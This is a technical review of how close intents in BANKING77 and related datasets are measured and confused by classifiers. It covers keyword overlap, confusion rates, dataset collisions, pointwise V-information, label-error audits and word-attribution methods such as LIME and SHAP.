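- card_arrival: card, new, arrived, still, waiting
- card_delivery_estimate: card, new, arrive, delivery, long

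They share two words out of eight, so the overlap is 0.25. If "arrived" and "arrive" count as the same word, they share three out of seven, or 0.43. The index also gives every word the same weight. Two intents can share nine keywords out of ten and still be easy to separate if the tenth appears in every request for one of them.

Measuring keyword overlap between intents also requires deciding which words are important. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* uses LIME, which hides random words in a request and estimates how much each word contributes to the probability a model assigns to the label. The paper applied LIME to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rather than to the small classifier whose errors the overlap was meant to help explain. Most BANKING77 intents had their own keywords, but a minority shared many of them. Another attribution method, SHAP, produced similar scores, with a correlation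 of 0.8.

Both methods give high scores to words associated with an intent's label, even if those words are also associated with similar intents. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* therefore proposes a variant that includes the full list of intents in the language model's prompt, which should raise the scores of words that distinguish one intent from another. Two intents could then overlap heavily in LIME's word lists but less in the new ones, even though the requests are the same.

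Shared vocabulary is also a poor guide to shared meaning. In *Redwood*, a study of overlapping intents, Larson and Leach (2022) quote "set an alarm for monday at 5pm" and "wake me up at noon tomorrow", two requests from different datasets that both set an alarm. They share one of twelve distinct words, an overlap of 0.08. The HWU64 request "remove the alarm set for ten pm" has the opposite intent but shares three of eleven distinct words with the first request, an overlap of 0.27. Larson and Leach's version of the index averages it over single words, adjacent pairs and adjacent triples, which lowers the two values to 0.03 and 0.09 but keeps them in the same order.

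### Confusion by a trained classifier

The confusion rate from intent a to intent b is

C(a → b) = (requests for a that the classifier labels b) / (all requests for a)

A classifier may assign card_delivery_estimate to 4 of the 40 test requests for card_arrival, a rate of 10%, but assign card_arrival to only 1 of the 40 requests for card_delivery_estimate, a rate of 2.5%. Cosine similarity and the Jaccard index are the same in both directions, so they can't represent this difference.

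Good classifiers make too few errors to give a useful error rate for most pairs of intents. BANKING77 has 5,852 ordered pairs, and the best DeepOpen run made 181 errors, which can cover at most 3% of them. Even a pair with a true error rate of 5% has a 13% chance of producing no errors in 40 requests.

One way around this is to use the classifier's probabilities, since a rival intent can receive 20% of the probability without ever being the top prediction. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) similarly trains a classifier to recognise words from their contextual embeddings, and takes the probability of mistaking one word for another as their similarity. This measure matched three sets of human ratings slightly better than cosine similarity did.

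Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, show that confusion counts can help a system find the right category. They sorted products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 categories by retrieving the ten category names closest to a product's text and asking a language model to choose one. The right category was missing from the ten in 14% of cases. They then recorded the system's errors on training examples and gave each category a "confusion partner", the one it was most often mistaken for in either direction. Adding the partners of the ten retrieved categories produced 18 candidates on average, which included the right one 98.1% of the time, compared with 92.4% for 20 candidates retrieved by similarity alone.

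Embedding similarity therefore missed many of the categories that the system mixed up. This is partly due to the method, because whenever retrieval left out the right category, the language model had to choose a wrong one, and that counted as a confusion even if the model could have told the two apart. With the partners included, the model also failed more often to choose the right category when it was available (21.9% of cases compared with 15.5%), evidently because having similar categories side by side made the choice harder.

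### Collisions between intents from different datasets

A confusion rate depends on the list of intents as well as on the classifier. Larson and Leach demonstrated this with the weather intent in CLINC150. BERT classified all of that intent's test requests correctly. When they added HWU64's get_weather as a 151st intent and retrained the classifier, accuracy on the same requests fell to 60%, because there were now two right answers and only one counted as correct.

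Larson and Leach say two intents collide when enough requests for one overlap in meaning with enough requests for the other. They identified 285 colliding pairs by hand among more than 700 intents from 13 datasets, including BANKING77, CLINC150 and HWU64. They then tested two ways of finding such pairs automatically. The simpler one trains a word-counting classifier on one dataset and runs it on all the requests for an intent from another dataset. If the classifier assigns 85 of 100 requests to the same intent, the score is 0.85, which suggests a duplicate. But the classifier has to assign every request to some intent, so an unrelated intent with uniform wording can also get a high score.

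The other method measures how well one intent covers another. For each request b in intent B, it finds the most similar request in intent A, and averages these similarities:

Coverage(A, B) = (1/|B|) Σ_b max_a sim(a, b)

Suppose A contains equal numbers of balance questions and transfer requests, while B contains only balance questions. If the best match in A for every request in B has a similarity of 0.9, A covers B at 0.9. If A's balance questions also have matches in B at 0.9, but the best matches for its transfer requests are only at 0.3, B covers A at the average, 0.6. The difference shows that A is the broader intent.

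Larson and Leach measured each method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen colliding pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-colliding pair. Coverage had an AUC of 0.963 with the better of two sentence encoders and 0.931 with the overlap of words, word pairs and word triples. The word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.756, on a somewhat different set of comparisons.

These are good results for finding duplicates in a large collection, but they don't show that coverage can distinguish duplicates from closely related intents. Most of the pairs without a collision were probably unrelated, since Larson and Leach sampled them from a much larger set of such pairs. The requests for card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate would also cover each other well, but merging those two intents would be a mistake.

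Larson and Leach used their hand-checked list to build Redwood, a dataset of 451 intents and 62,216 requests. They merged colliding intents where the result made sense, removed some broad intents that overlapped with several narrow ones, and kept only intents with at least 50 requests. For comparison, they also joined the 13 datasets without resolving any collisions, which produced 619 intents. MobileBERT, a small relative of BERT, got 91.3% right on Redwood and 86.1% on the unresolved version. Each version had its own test set, so the gap of 5.2 points is not a clean measure of the damage. The accuracy by number of collisions in the unresolved version is more informative:

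| Collisions per intent | Number of intents | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 322 | 91% |
| 1 | 74 | 80% |
| 2 | 42 | 81% |
| 3 | 51 | 79% |
| 4 | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 11 | 80% |
| 6 | 13 | 89% |
| 14 | 8 | 57% |

MobileBERT's accuracy was surprisingly high, at 80% with one collision and 89% with six. If two intents of equal size mean exactly the same thing, a classifier that relies on meaning can only guess between them and should get about half the requests right. Some collisions are only partial, which explains part of the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that the network learned the nuances of each intent.

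Some of those nuances may be habits of wording in the source dataset. The three music requests that Larson and Leach print from the Snips dataset all begin with "play", while those from DSTC-8 begin with "I want to hear", "I would like to listen to" and "I'd like to listen to". The user wants the same thing in both cases. Separating the two intents by the word "play" is a lexical shortcut that raises a classifier's accuracy.

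### Distance from the training examples

These measures describe intents, but requests for the same intent can differ greatly in difficulty. To select harder test requests, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Commercial Intent Detection Services with Practice-Driven Evaluations*, measure how far each request's wording is from that of its intent's training requests. They join the training requests into one text and turn this text and the test request into TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in each text and give more weight to those found in few other texts. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is high if the texts share many of the heavily weighted words.

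With equal weights and no repeated words, the similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. If the only training request for query_alarm is "what alarms do i have", the test request "what alarms i have set" shares four of its five words with it, so the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. If the only training request for set_alarm is "set an alarm for seven am", the test request "wake me up at nine am on friday" shares only "am" with it, so the similarity is about 0.14.

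By this measure, the first test request is easy and the second is hard. The measure doesn't reflect that "set" is typical of a rival intent, because Qi and colleagues treat each intent separately. It also doesn't reflect that "wake me up" may have no serious rival. It is a reasonable measure of unfamiliar wording, but other things also make a request difficult.

### Conflicting neighbours

A request's nearest neighbours can show whether it resembles requests from other intents. *Azimuth* (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for analysing classification errors, developed at the software company ServiceNow. The tool embeds all the requests with a sentence encoder and tags the suspicious ones. According to ServiceNow's *Similarity Analysis*, a request is tagged conflicting_neighbors if at least 90% of its nearest neighbours have a different label (for example,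 18 or more out of 20). It is tagged no_close if even its nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity below 0.5.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues tried this on CLINC150 with DistilBERT, which classified 93.9% of the validation requests correctly. Accuracy was about 25% lower than average on requests with conflicting neighbours and about 10% lower on those with no close neighbour. Conflicting neighbours therefore seem to be a bigger problem than unfamiliar wording, at least in this dataset, although only 26 requests had no close neighbour.

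The encoder that found the neighbours was separate from the classifier, which makes this better evidence than a score based on the classifier's own behaviour. But a conflict may occur because the two intents are close, because their definitions overlap, or because the request's label is wrong. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues used the similarity tags to find 18 mislabelled requests in the validation data and 25 in the training data, including four labelled "change accent" instead of "change account". A correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from labelling mistakes.

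The rule also works badly for intents with few training examples. If an intent has only two, at least 18 of any 20 neighbours must belong to other intents, so every request for it gets the tag. A few-shot setting would need fewer neighbours or a lower threshold.

Azimuth also uses neighbours to measure how similar intents are. For every training request, it estimates the probability of each intent from the labels of the five nearest neighbours and how tightly they are packed. Averaging these probabilities over all of an intent's requests gives its overlap with itself and with each other intent, and these values add up to one. Unlike a comparison of average embeddings, this measure would distinguish the two intents in the earlier two-dimensional example. ServiceNow's *Class Overlap* says only that high overlap may come with poor definitions, wrong labels or confusion by the model.

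### Pointwise V-information

A different approach measures how much reading the request helps a particular kind of model. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, start from the observation that encrypting a text leaves all its information in place but makes it useless to a classifier. They therefore measure only the information that a given family of models, V, can use. This requires fine-tuning the model twice, once normally and once with an empty text in place of every request. The second model, g, can only learn how common each label is. For a request x with label y, and with g′ as the normal model, pointwise V-information is

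PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

This is how much the log-probability of the true label rises when the model sees the text, compared with seeing no text. A low value means the request is difficult, and a negative value means the text made the true label less probable.

With 77 equally common intents, the model without text gives each label a probability of 1/77, which contributes 6.27 bits. The score then depends only on the probability of the right intent:

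| Probability of the right intent | PVI |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.1 bits |
| 55% | 5.4 bits |
| 45% | 5.1 bits |
| 1% | −0.4 bits |

In the datasets that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, which have two or three labels, predictions started to go wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits. That threshold does not work for 77 intents. If a classifier has narrowed the choice to two close intents and gives the right one a probability of 45%, its prediction is wrong but the PVI is still 5.1 bits. Nearly all of those bits come from ruling out the other 75 intents, as with the PMI of "arrive". If the gain is measured between the two close intents alone, starting from 50% each, it is 0.14 bits when the right intent gets 55% and the prediction is correct, and −0.15 bits when the right intent gets 45% and the prediction is wrong.

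A very low PVI is often a sign of a bad label. "Cynthia chewed." has one of the lowest scores on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It is labelled ungrammatical and has a PVI of −3.5 bits, but it is arguably grammatical. PVI scores are fairly stable across models on SNLI, where correlations between models are above 0.80, but less so on CoLA, where the correlations range from 0.40 to 0.65. The scores also depend on the dataset, so "That was great!" may be easier to classify among film reviews than among restaurant reviews.

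Lin, Papangelis and colleagues, in *Selective In-Context Data Augmentation for Intent Detection using Pointwise V-Information*, applied the measure to intents. A language model wrote extra training requests for each intent, and they fine-tuned RoBERTa on these and ten real examples per intent. On BANKING77, adding requests with high PVI raised accuracy from 86.1% to 87.4%, while adding those with low PVI lowered it to 74.0%. HWU64 and CLINC150 showed the same pattern. Many of the low-PVI requests, which are the difficult ones, probably didn't match the intent they were written for.

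PVI is more useful for studying shortcuts when researchers change the text and recalculate PVI. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in SNLI, 92% to 95% of the information BERT could use remained, depending on the label. In a dataset of offensive posts, the full text contained 0.72 bits of usable information on average. Deleting everything except 50 possibly offensive words left 0.49 bits. Shuffling the words in alarm requests would show how much of the information that separates set_alarm from query_alarm is in the words alone and how much is in their order.

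### Requests on which the measures disagree

Intents with similar meanings often share vocabulary and are often confused with each other, but not always. The two alarm intents share their main words, yet the services that Liu and colleagues tested told them apart easily. The classifier confused CLINC150's weather with HWU64's get_weather only because the two intents mean the same thing.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues describe a request for which all three differ. It mentions "travel time" and has the label "distance". The training requests most similar in meaning also had the label "distance", but did not contain the word "travel". Training requests that did contain it mostly had the label "travel alert", which DistilBERT predicted with 41% confidence. Attribution scores showed that "travel" and "time" were the most important words, so the prediction followed the request's vocabulary rather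 than its meaning.

This is roughly what a lexical shortcut should look like. A good test would be to replace "travel" with "driving" and check whether the prediction changes. But confidence was low and no training example was very close, so the classifier may never have seen anything like this request and may have been more or less guessing.

Another of their examples is "how do I ask about the weather in chinese", which is labeled "translate" but which DistilBERT classified as "weather". The word "weather" may have caused the error. But the request is also about the weather in one sense, so an encoder that groups requests by topic could place it among weather requests without relying on any single word.

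### Why a classifier's errors cannot explain themselves

Some of these measures are calculated from the errors they are supposed to explain. If card_arrival and card_delivery_estimate count as difficult because a classifier confuses them, calling them difficult only restates the confusion and doesn't explain it.

PVI has this problem in a less obvious form. When all intents are equally common, it equals a constant minus the cross-entropy loss in bits. If requests with low PVI are often misclassified, that shows only that the classifier gets requests wrong when it gives the correct intent a low probability. Using scores from a second model avoids the strict circularity, but a model trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcuts and wrong labels.

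*Hybrid Attribution Priors* uses a measure that depends partly on the classifier. It defines a request's difficulty as the keyword overlap between its true intent and the intent the classifier wrongly predicted. The keywords don't come from the classifier, but its wrong prediction determines which two intents are compared. Correctly classified requests therefore have no difficulty level, so these levels can't be used to compare them with misclassified ones.

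The circularity is harmless for many practical purposes. Gupta and colleagues only needed to know which categories their system was likely to mix up, and past errors are a sensible guide to that. Explaining the errors requires a measure that researchers can calculate for every pair of intents before training the classifier. They could then check whether, among pairs about equally similar in meaning, those with more shared vocabulary produce more errors. If they do, the shared words probably contribute to the errors, and if they don't, shared vocabulary was mostly a sign that the intents were close in meaning.

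## Audits of labels and intent definitions

Any comparison between shared vocabulary and errors assumes that the labels are right. A reasonable prediction can be counted as an error because the request is mislabeled, the definitions of two intents overlap, or the customer could have meant either one. These problems are most likely between closely related intents, which people also find hard to tell apart, so the resulting errors can look just like those caused by lexical shortcuts.

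### A search for wrong labels in BANKING77

The best-known audit of an intent dataset is *Label Errors in BANKING77* (Ying and Thomas, 2022). Ying and Thomas began it after their own classifier assigned requests with up to sixteen different labels to a single intent. When they read some of the requests, many labels seemed wrong, so they used two automatic methods to search all 10,003 training requests for label errors.

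The first method, confident learning, looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. Ying and Thomas trained a classifier on nine tenths of the data at a time and used it to predict the intents of the remaining tenth. As Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) explain in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the method uses such predictions to estimate how many examples with each label really belong to each of the other classes, and adds these estimates to get a total number of errors. For each example, it then subtracts the probability of the most likely other label from that of the given label, and it flags the examples with the lowest differences, up to that total. If a request has the label card_arrival, but the classifier gives card_arrival 10% and card_delivery_estimate 80%, the difference is −0.7 and the method will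 probably flag it. In BANKING77 it flagged 965 requests across 75 of the 77 intents.

The second method looks for pairs of requests whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85 but whose labels differ. It flagged 590 requests from 49 intents, with the most (42) from card_arrival. Only 127 requests were flagged by both methods, and the two methods suggested the same replacement label for just 80 of those. Together they flagged 1,428 requests, or 14% of the training data.

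Some of the printed examples are near-duplicates with different labels. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labelled card_arrival, while a request asking how long a new card takes to come is labelled card_delivery_estimate. Others are plainly mislabelled, such as "how many days processing new card?", labelled contactless_not_working. Some intents also include requests that have little in common. The label card_not_working fits "I cannot seem to use my card", but it is also applied to a question about checking security settings in the app and to the message "HOW LONG TO TAKE THE TIME TO SOLVE".

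### How many of the flags are real errors

Ying and Thomas don't report checking each flag. They describe their reading of the labels as preliminary and leave manual verification to future work. The 14% is therefore the share of requests flagged by an algorithm. The true error rate could be much lower, or it could be higher, since neither method finds every mistake.

Northcutt and colleagues did have people check flags from confident learning, in ten datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers saw each flagged example and chose between the given label, the suggested one, both and neither. A flag counted as an error if fewer than three of them chose the given label. On average, 51% of the flags passed this test. The results for the three text datasets were:

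| Dataset | Flags checked | Counted as errors | Majority for the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 22 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 173 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 302 |

Of all the flags on text, 64% counted as errors, but most workers agreed with the suggested correction for only 21%. No answer had a majority for the other 43%, so these seem more like ambiguous examples than mistakes.

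Across all ten datasets, the share of confirmed flags ranged from 15% for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 90% for AudioSet, a dataset of sound clips. If the same range held for the 965 confident-learning flags in BANKING77, about 145 to 865 labels would be wrong, or 1.4% to 8.6% of the training data. This is a very rough guess, because none of the ten datasets resembles a list of banking intents. The cosine flags are probably weaker evidence, because close intents should produce similar requests with different labels, and the method doesn't measure whether a small difference in wording matters.

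If a classifier relies on a lexical shortcut, it will confidently disagree with some correct labels, and confident learning may report those labels as errors. In the earlier invented example, a classifier that linked "please" to card_arrival could cause the method to flag a polite, correctly labelled request for a delivery estimate. Cleanlab's *Text Classification with Noisy Labels*, a tutorial that applies confident learning to part of a BANKING77 variant, says that the flagged requests include ambiguous and out-of-scope ones as well as mislabelled ones.

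### Whether deletion made the task easier

After Ying and Thomas deleted all 1,428 flagged requests, a supervised classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, and its F1 score from 0.878 to 0.920. (They report the gain in F1 as 4.5%, but it is 4.2 percentage points.) They also grouped the requests without using the labels. The adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the groups matched the intents (1 is a perfect match), rose from 0.634 to 0.686.

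These gains don't show that the classifier learned more from cleaner data. Ying and Thomas used five-fold cross-validation within each version, so deleting the flagged requests removed them from both the training and test portions. The classifier got about 1,180 requests wrong in the full dataset and 650 in the trimmed one, about 530 fewer. If it had originally misclassified 530 of the 1,428 deleted requests, or 37%, deleting them would produce the whole gain even if its predictions on the remaining requests didn't change. It seems quite likely that it misclassified that many, because one of the two methods selected requests that a similar classifier got wrong.

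Deletion probably also removed some good but difficult examples. *Self-Filtering*, by Wei, Sun and colleagues, describes this problem in methods that discard training examples with a high loss. Correctly labelled examples near the boundary between two classes also have a high loss, so these methods discard them along with the mislabelled ones, and the classifier then does worse on new data. For close intents, the classifier learns the distinction from these boundary examples.

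A fairer experiment would change only the training data and keep the same carefully checked test set. Amazon's *Learning under label noise impact and mitigation* describes such a design for a voice assistant, in which the model is trained on noisy labels and tested on labels checked by experienced annotators. Another useful control would be to delete 1,428 difficult but correctly labelled requests. If accuracy rose about as much, the original gain could have come from removing difficult requests rather than wrong labels.

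Correcting labels by hand can still make a large difference. In *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, Niu and Penn (2019) corrected ATIS, an older dataset of flight enquiries in which the task is to label details such as cities and dates. They found mistakes in 132 of 4,978 training requests and 46 of 893 test requests. Fixing these reduced the systems' errors by 19% to 52%. Because they also corrected the test set, the reduction reflects both better training data and fairer scoring, but they did keep the difficult requests in the dataset.

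### Later work on the labels

BANKING77 doesn't seem to have a hand-corrected version in common use. The closest thing to a later human review is in *Breaking the Bank with ChatGPT* (Loukas, Stogiannidis et al., 2023), for which an expert read ten requests per intent and chose the three most representative. GPT-4 scored 83.1% with these examples in its prompt, compared with 74.2% with three random requests per intent. The nine-point gain shows that clear examples help considerably, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because a request can illustrate its intent poorly and still be labeled correctly.

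Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Clarity*, used an automatic filter that removed 5% of the real training requests in BANKING77 as low quality. One of their examples is a request asking why a payment is still pending, which annotators could label as a pending card payment or a pending transfer. The filter is designed to remove requests that are too easy as well as those with suspicious labels, so the 5% is not an estimate of label errors.

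Most researchers have kept using the original labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) acknowledges the criticism but keeps them so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. Song and colleagues still used the original 3,080 test requests in October 2026. In *NLU++* (2022), a later dataset from PolyAI, the company that released BANKING77, Casanueva, Vulić and colleagues allow a message to have several labels at once. This avoids some forced choices between overlapping intents.

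Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues found only 43 wrong labels among the 18,000 training and validation requests in CLINC150, but they did not recheck the whole dataset.

### What separates card_arrival from card_delivery_estimate

Correcting a label requires a definition of the intent. According to Hugging Face's *BANKING77* page, experts labelled the data, but the dataset provides only short names for the intents. Readers usually infer from these names that card_arrival covers missing cards and card_delivery_estimate covers questions about delivery times. *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* sorts the intents into broader groups consistent with this interpretation, with card_arrival under card problems and card_delivery_estimate under general enquiries.

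The card_arrival label in BANKING77 covers several kinds of request. A copy of the dataset that the user sneha23z uploaded to Hugging Face displays 100 of the label's 153 training requests. Many complain about a missing card, but 27 ask about tracking, often for a card that may not be late. Ten ask only when a card will come or how long it takes, such as "When will I get my new card?" and "How long does it take for a new card to ship?" One asks for faster delivery, and another, "WHAT IS THE SOLUTION OF THIS PROBLEM", could belong to almost any intent.

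So many requests about tracking are labeled card_arrival that the annotators probably put them there deliberately. If so, a classifier that associates "track" with this intent has learned their convention. The labels on the ten questions about timing are harder to justify. Either they are wrong, or card_arrival means something like "anything about a card in the post" and overlaps with card_delivery_estimate.

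Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAINSTOD*, found that this pair causes real trouble. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on eleven dialogue datasets at once and had it write the name of the intent. Of the 80 test requests for the two card intents, it confused 14, or 17.5%, compared with 5% to 8% in the three other groups of similar intents they list. They print three of the 14:

| Request | Label in the dataset | Prediction |
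|---|---|---|
| I am waiting for my card to arrive. | card_delivery_estimate | card_arrival |
| How long will it take to arrive? | card_delivery_estimate | card_arrival |
| How long does a card delivery take? | card_arrival | card_delivery_estimate |

In the first and third cases, the prediction fits the intent names better than the label does. The second and third requests are almost the same question but have opposite labels, so no sensible definition would make both labels right.

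Teng and colleagues blame the short intent names. They argue that without descriptions, the model has to memorise which requests go with which name because it can't work this out from the meaning. They propose adding descriptions and examples but did not test this. Their results suggest that the short names are only part of the explanation. With the same names, the same Llama 2 model scored 94.35% on BANKING77 when fine-tuned on that dataset alone, compared with 92.89% when trained on all the datasets. Descriptions also can't fix a wrong test label. If a description taught the model that questions about delivery times belong in card_delivery_estimate, its answer to the third request would still be marked wrong.

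The three errors are also consistent with a lexical shortcut. The model assigned both requests with "arrive" to card_arrival and the one with "delivery" to card_delivery_estimate. In the 100 training requests for card_arrival, forms of "deliver" are more common than forms of "arrive", by 18 to 10, so the model may have matched words in the request to words in the intent names. Or it may have understood the first and third requests and guessed on the second. Replacing "arrive" with "come" would help distinguish these explanations, but it wouldn't settle which label is right. If many unrelated language models made the same confusions, that would be another reason to suspect the labels.

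Overlap between intents also affects new training data. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) examined requests that a language model had written for a given intent and found that ambiguity came mainly from terms that could point to another label and from intents that overlap in meaning. Clearer wording can fix the first problem but not the second.

### How wrong labels create shortcuts

Wrong labels can reinforce a shortcut, as Grunenwald and colleagues' experiment suggested, and they can also weaken the evidence from the words that should decide between two intents. In the invented counts used earlier, "how long" appeared in 5 requests for card_arrival and 20 for card_delivery_estimate, which gave 2 bits of evidence for card_delivery_estimate. If annotators had labelled five of those 20 requests card_arrival, and five card_arrival requests without the phrase card_delivery_estimate, the counts would be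 10 and 15, and the evidence would fall to about 0.6 bits. "Please" would still give 2 bits for card_arrival, so it would now outweigh "how long".

In a few-shot setting with five examples per intent, one mislabeled request makes up a fifth of the classifier's training data for that intent, and every incidental word in the request becomes part of that data.

Labelling mistakes affect the test score differently depending on whether they follow a pattern. A classifier can't predict a careless slip, so it will usually choose the right intent and be marked wrong. But if annotators tended to choose card_arrival whenever they saw "arrive", the classifier can learn the same association and be marked correct for repeating their mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found something similar with mislabelled test images, where larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones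 did, and the corrected labels less often.

### The limit on measured accuracy

Let e be the share of test requests with a wrong label, a the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled requests, and r the share of wrong labels that it reproduces. Its measured accuracy is then

M = a(1 − e) + re

A perfect classifier has a = 1 and r = 0, so it scores 1 − e. The table applies this to the 3,080 test requests in BANKING77. The last column compares the number of wrong labels with the roughly 156 errors made by SPACE-3, whose 94.94% is the highest score Song and colleagues list. This comparison assumes that SPACE-3 never reproduced a wrong label.

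| Wrong test labels | Number of requests | Highest score for a perfect classifier | Share of SPACE-3's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 99.0% | 20% |
| 2% | 62 | 98.0% | 40% |
| 3.3% | 102 | 96.7% | 65% |
| 5% | 154 | 95.0% | 99% |

The 3.3% row uses Northcutt and colleagues' estimate of the average label error rate across their ten datasets. At that rate, about two thirds of the best system's remaining errors would be due to faulty labels, and about 54 would have other causes, including shortcuts.

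The calculation also limits how common careless mistakes can be. If classifiers never reproduce them, at most 5.1% of the test labels can be wrong, because SPACE-3 matched 94.94% of the labels. If every flagged training label were wrong and the test data had the same error rate, 14.3%, a classifier that always chose the correct intent would score only 85.7%. To reach 94.94%, SPACE-3 would have had to reproduce at least 65% of the wrong labels. It could do so only if most of the mistakes followed a pattern, and many of them would then probably be better described as conventions.

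Ambiguous requests have a smaller effect on the limit on accuracy. If a tenth of the requests fit two intents equally well and annotators chose between them at random, the best possible classifier would still match half of those labels and score 95%. Having several people label the same real queries would show how common such requests are.

The worse of two classifiers can score higher when some test labels are wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong because annotators followed keywords. A classifier that identifies every intent correctly scores 97%. Another misclassifies 2% of the correctly labelled requests but scores 97.5%, because it has learned to follow the same keywords and reproduces 80% of the annotators' mistakes.

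## Error analysis: whether mistakes fall where intents share keywords

If lexical shortcuts make classifiers confuse close intents, most errors should fall between intents that share important words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports this pattern in BANKING77 and attributes it to spurious token co-occurrence, which is essentially a lexical shortcut. The pattern is probably real, but it is weak evidence about the cause, and how much it shows depends largely on how the paper identified important words.

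### Three ways to score words

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients compute attribution scores in different ways. The table shows invented probabilities that a classifier might give to two intents when it sees only some of the words in "Card hasn't arrived", a request that belongs to card_arrival.

| Words left in the request | card_arrival | card_delivery_estimate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 1% |
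| card | 4% | 4% |
| hasn't | 4% | 1% |
| arrived | 34% | 34% |
| card hasn't | 10% | 1% |
| card arrived | 46% | 46% |
| hasn't arrived | 70% | 10% |
| card hasn't arrived | 91% | 7% |

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which repeatedly deletes random words from the request and records the classifier's probability for one chosen label each time. It then fits a simple formula in which each word that is present adds a fixed amount, its score, to the probability. Versions closer to the original get more weight in the fit. If all eight versions in the table have equal weight, the scores for card_arrival are 10.5 percentage points for "card", 22.5 for "hasn't" and 55.5 for "arrived". The formula is only approximate, and predicts 77% for the full request instead of the classifier's 91%, because the words have more effect together than separately.

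Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which adds the words one at a time and averages each word's effect over every possible order. Three words have six orders. "Hasn't" adds 3 points in the two orders where it comes first, 6 points after "card" alone, 36 points after "arrived" alone, and 45 points in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 23. In general, the score of word i in a request of n words is

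φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S is any set of the other words and f is the label's probability when the classifier sees only those words. "Card" scores 11 and "arrived" scores 56, so the three scores add up to exactly 90 points, the difference between no words and the full request.

A 12-word request has 4,096 versions, so SHAP usually works from a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's fitting procedure produces SHAP scores if it weights the versions differently, so it's unsurprising that the two methods nearly agree here.

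Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which deletes no words but needs access to the inside of the network. A neural classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The method starts with all these numbers at zero and raises them in small steps to their real values. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the label's probability changes as each number changes. The score of a single number xᵢ is

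IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the probability of the label and α goes from 0 (all zeros) to 1 (the full request). A word's score is the sum over its embedding. If the classifier gives card_arrival 1% at the start, the scores of the three words again add up to 90 points. Using only the gradient at the full request would be simpler, but a classifier that is already certain barely reacts to small changes, so even a decisive word could score close to zero.

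The table isn't enough to calculate these scores, because they depend on what the network does when a word is only partly present. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, repeats the objection that words have no such intermediate state, so the scores can be inaccurate.

The methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole increase in output to the input that ends at 1, while averaging over orders splits it equally between the two. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

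### Typical words and distinguishing words

In the example, LIME and SHAP both rank "arrived" far above "hasn't". This ranking reasonably explains why card_arrival is probable at all, since its probability falls to 10% without "arrived". But "arrived" is just as typical of card_delivery_estimate. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each label separately, so their explanation of card_arrival doesn't take card_delivery_estimate into account.

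Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, explain why a classifier chose one label rather than another. They consider only the probability that the two labels have between them,

p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

and measure how much label a's share falls when they remove a word. For the full request, card_arrival has 91/98, or 93%. Without "arrived" it still has 10/11, or 91%, but without "hasn't" it has 46/92, or 50%. "Hasn't" is therefore worth 43 points and "arrived" only 2, which reverses the ranking from LIME and SHAP.

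A word or pattern can affect a classifier's choice between a label and one alternative, but not its choice between that label and another. Jacovi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers tend to choose "follows" when the first sentence contains all the content words of the second. Removing information about this overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation lowered the share of "follows" relative to "neither" by 43 points, but relative to "contradicts" by less than one point.

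*Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) gives an example in which "alarm", a word typical of every alarm intent, also distinguishes setting an alarm from setting up a meeting. A list of an intent's most important words will therefore mix typical words with distinguishing ones if it is compiled without comparing that intent to a specific other intent.

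### The overlap analysis in BANKING77

*Hybrid Attribution Priors* uses lists of this kind to compare the words with high LIME scores for each pair of intents. It calls the minority of intents that share many of these words "confused classes". It then selects the 15 intents with the most errors from a RoBERTa classifier with ordinary training, and sorts the errors by the keyword overlap of the intents involved. Most of the errors are between intents with high overlap.

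The paper doesn't specify whether this classifier had five training examples per intent or the full training set. Its accuracy was 74.0% with five examples and 92.6% with the full set, or about 800 and 227 errors on the 3,080 test requests. The amount of training data matters because a classifier with five examples per intent may not have seen enough to learn the difference between two intents.

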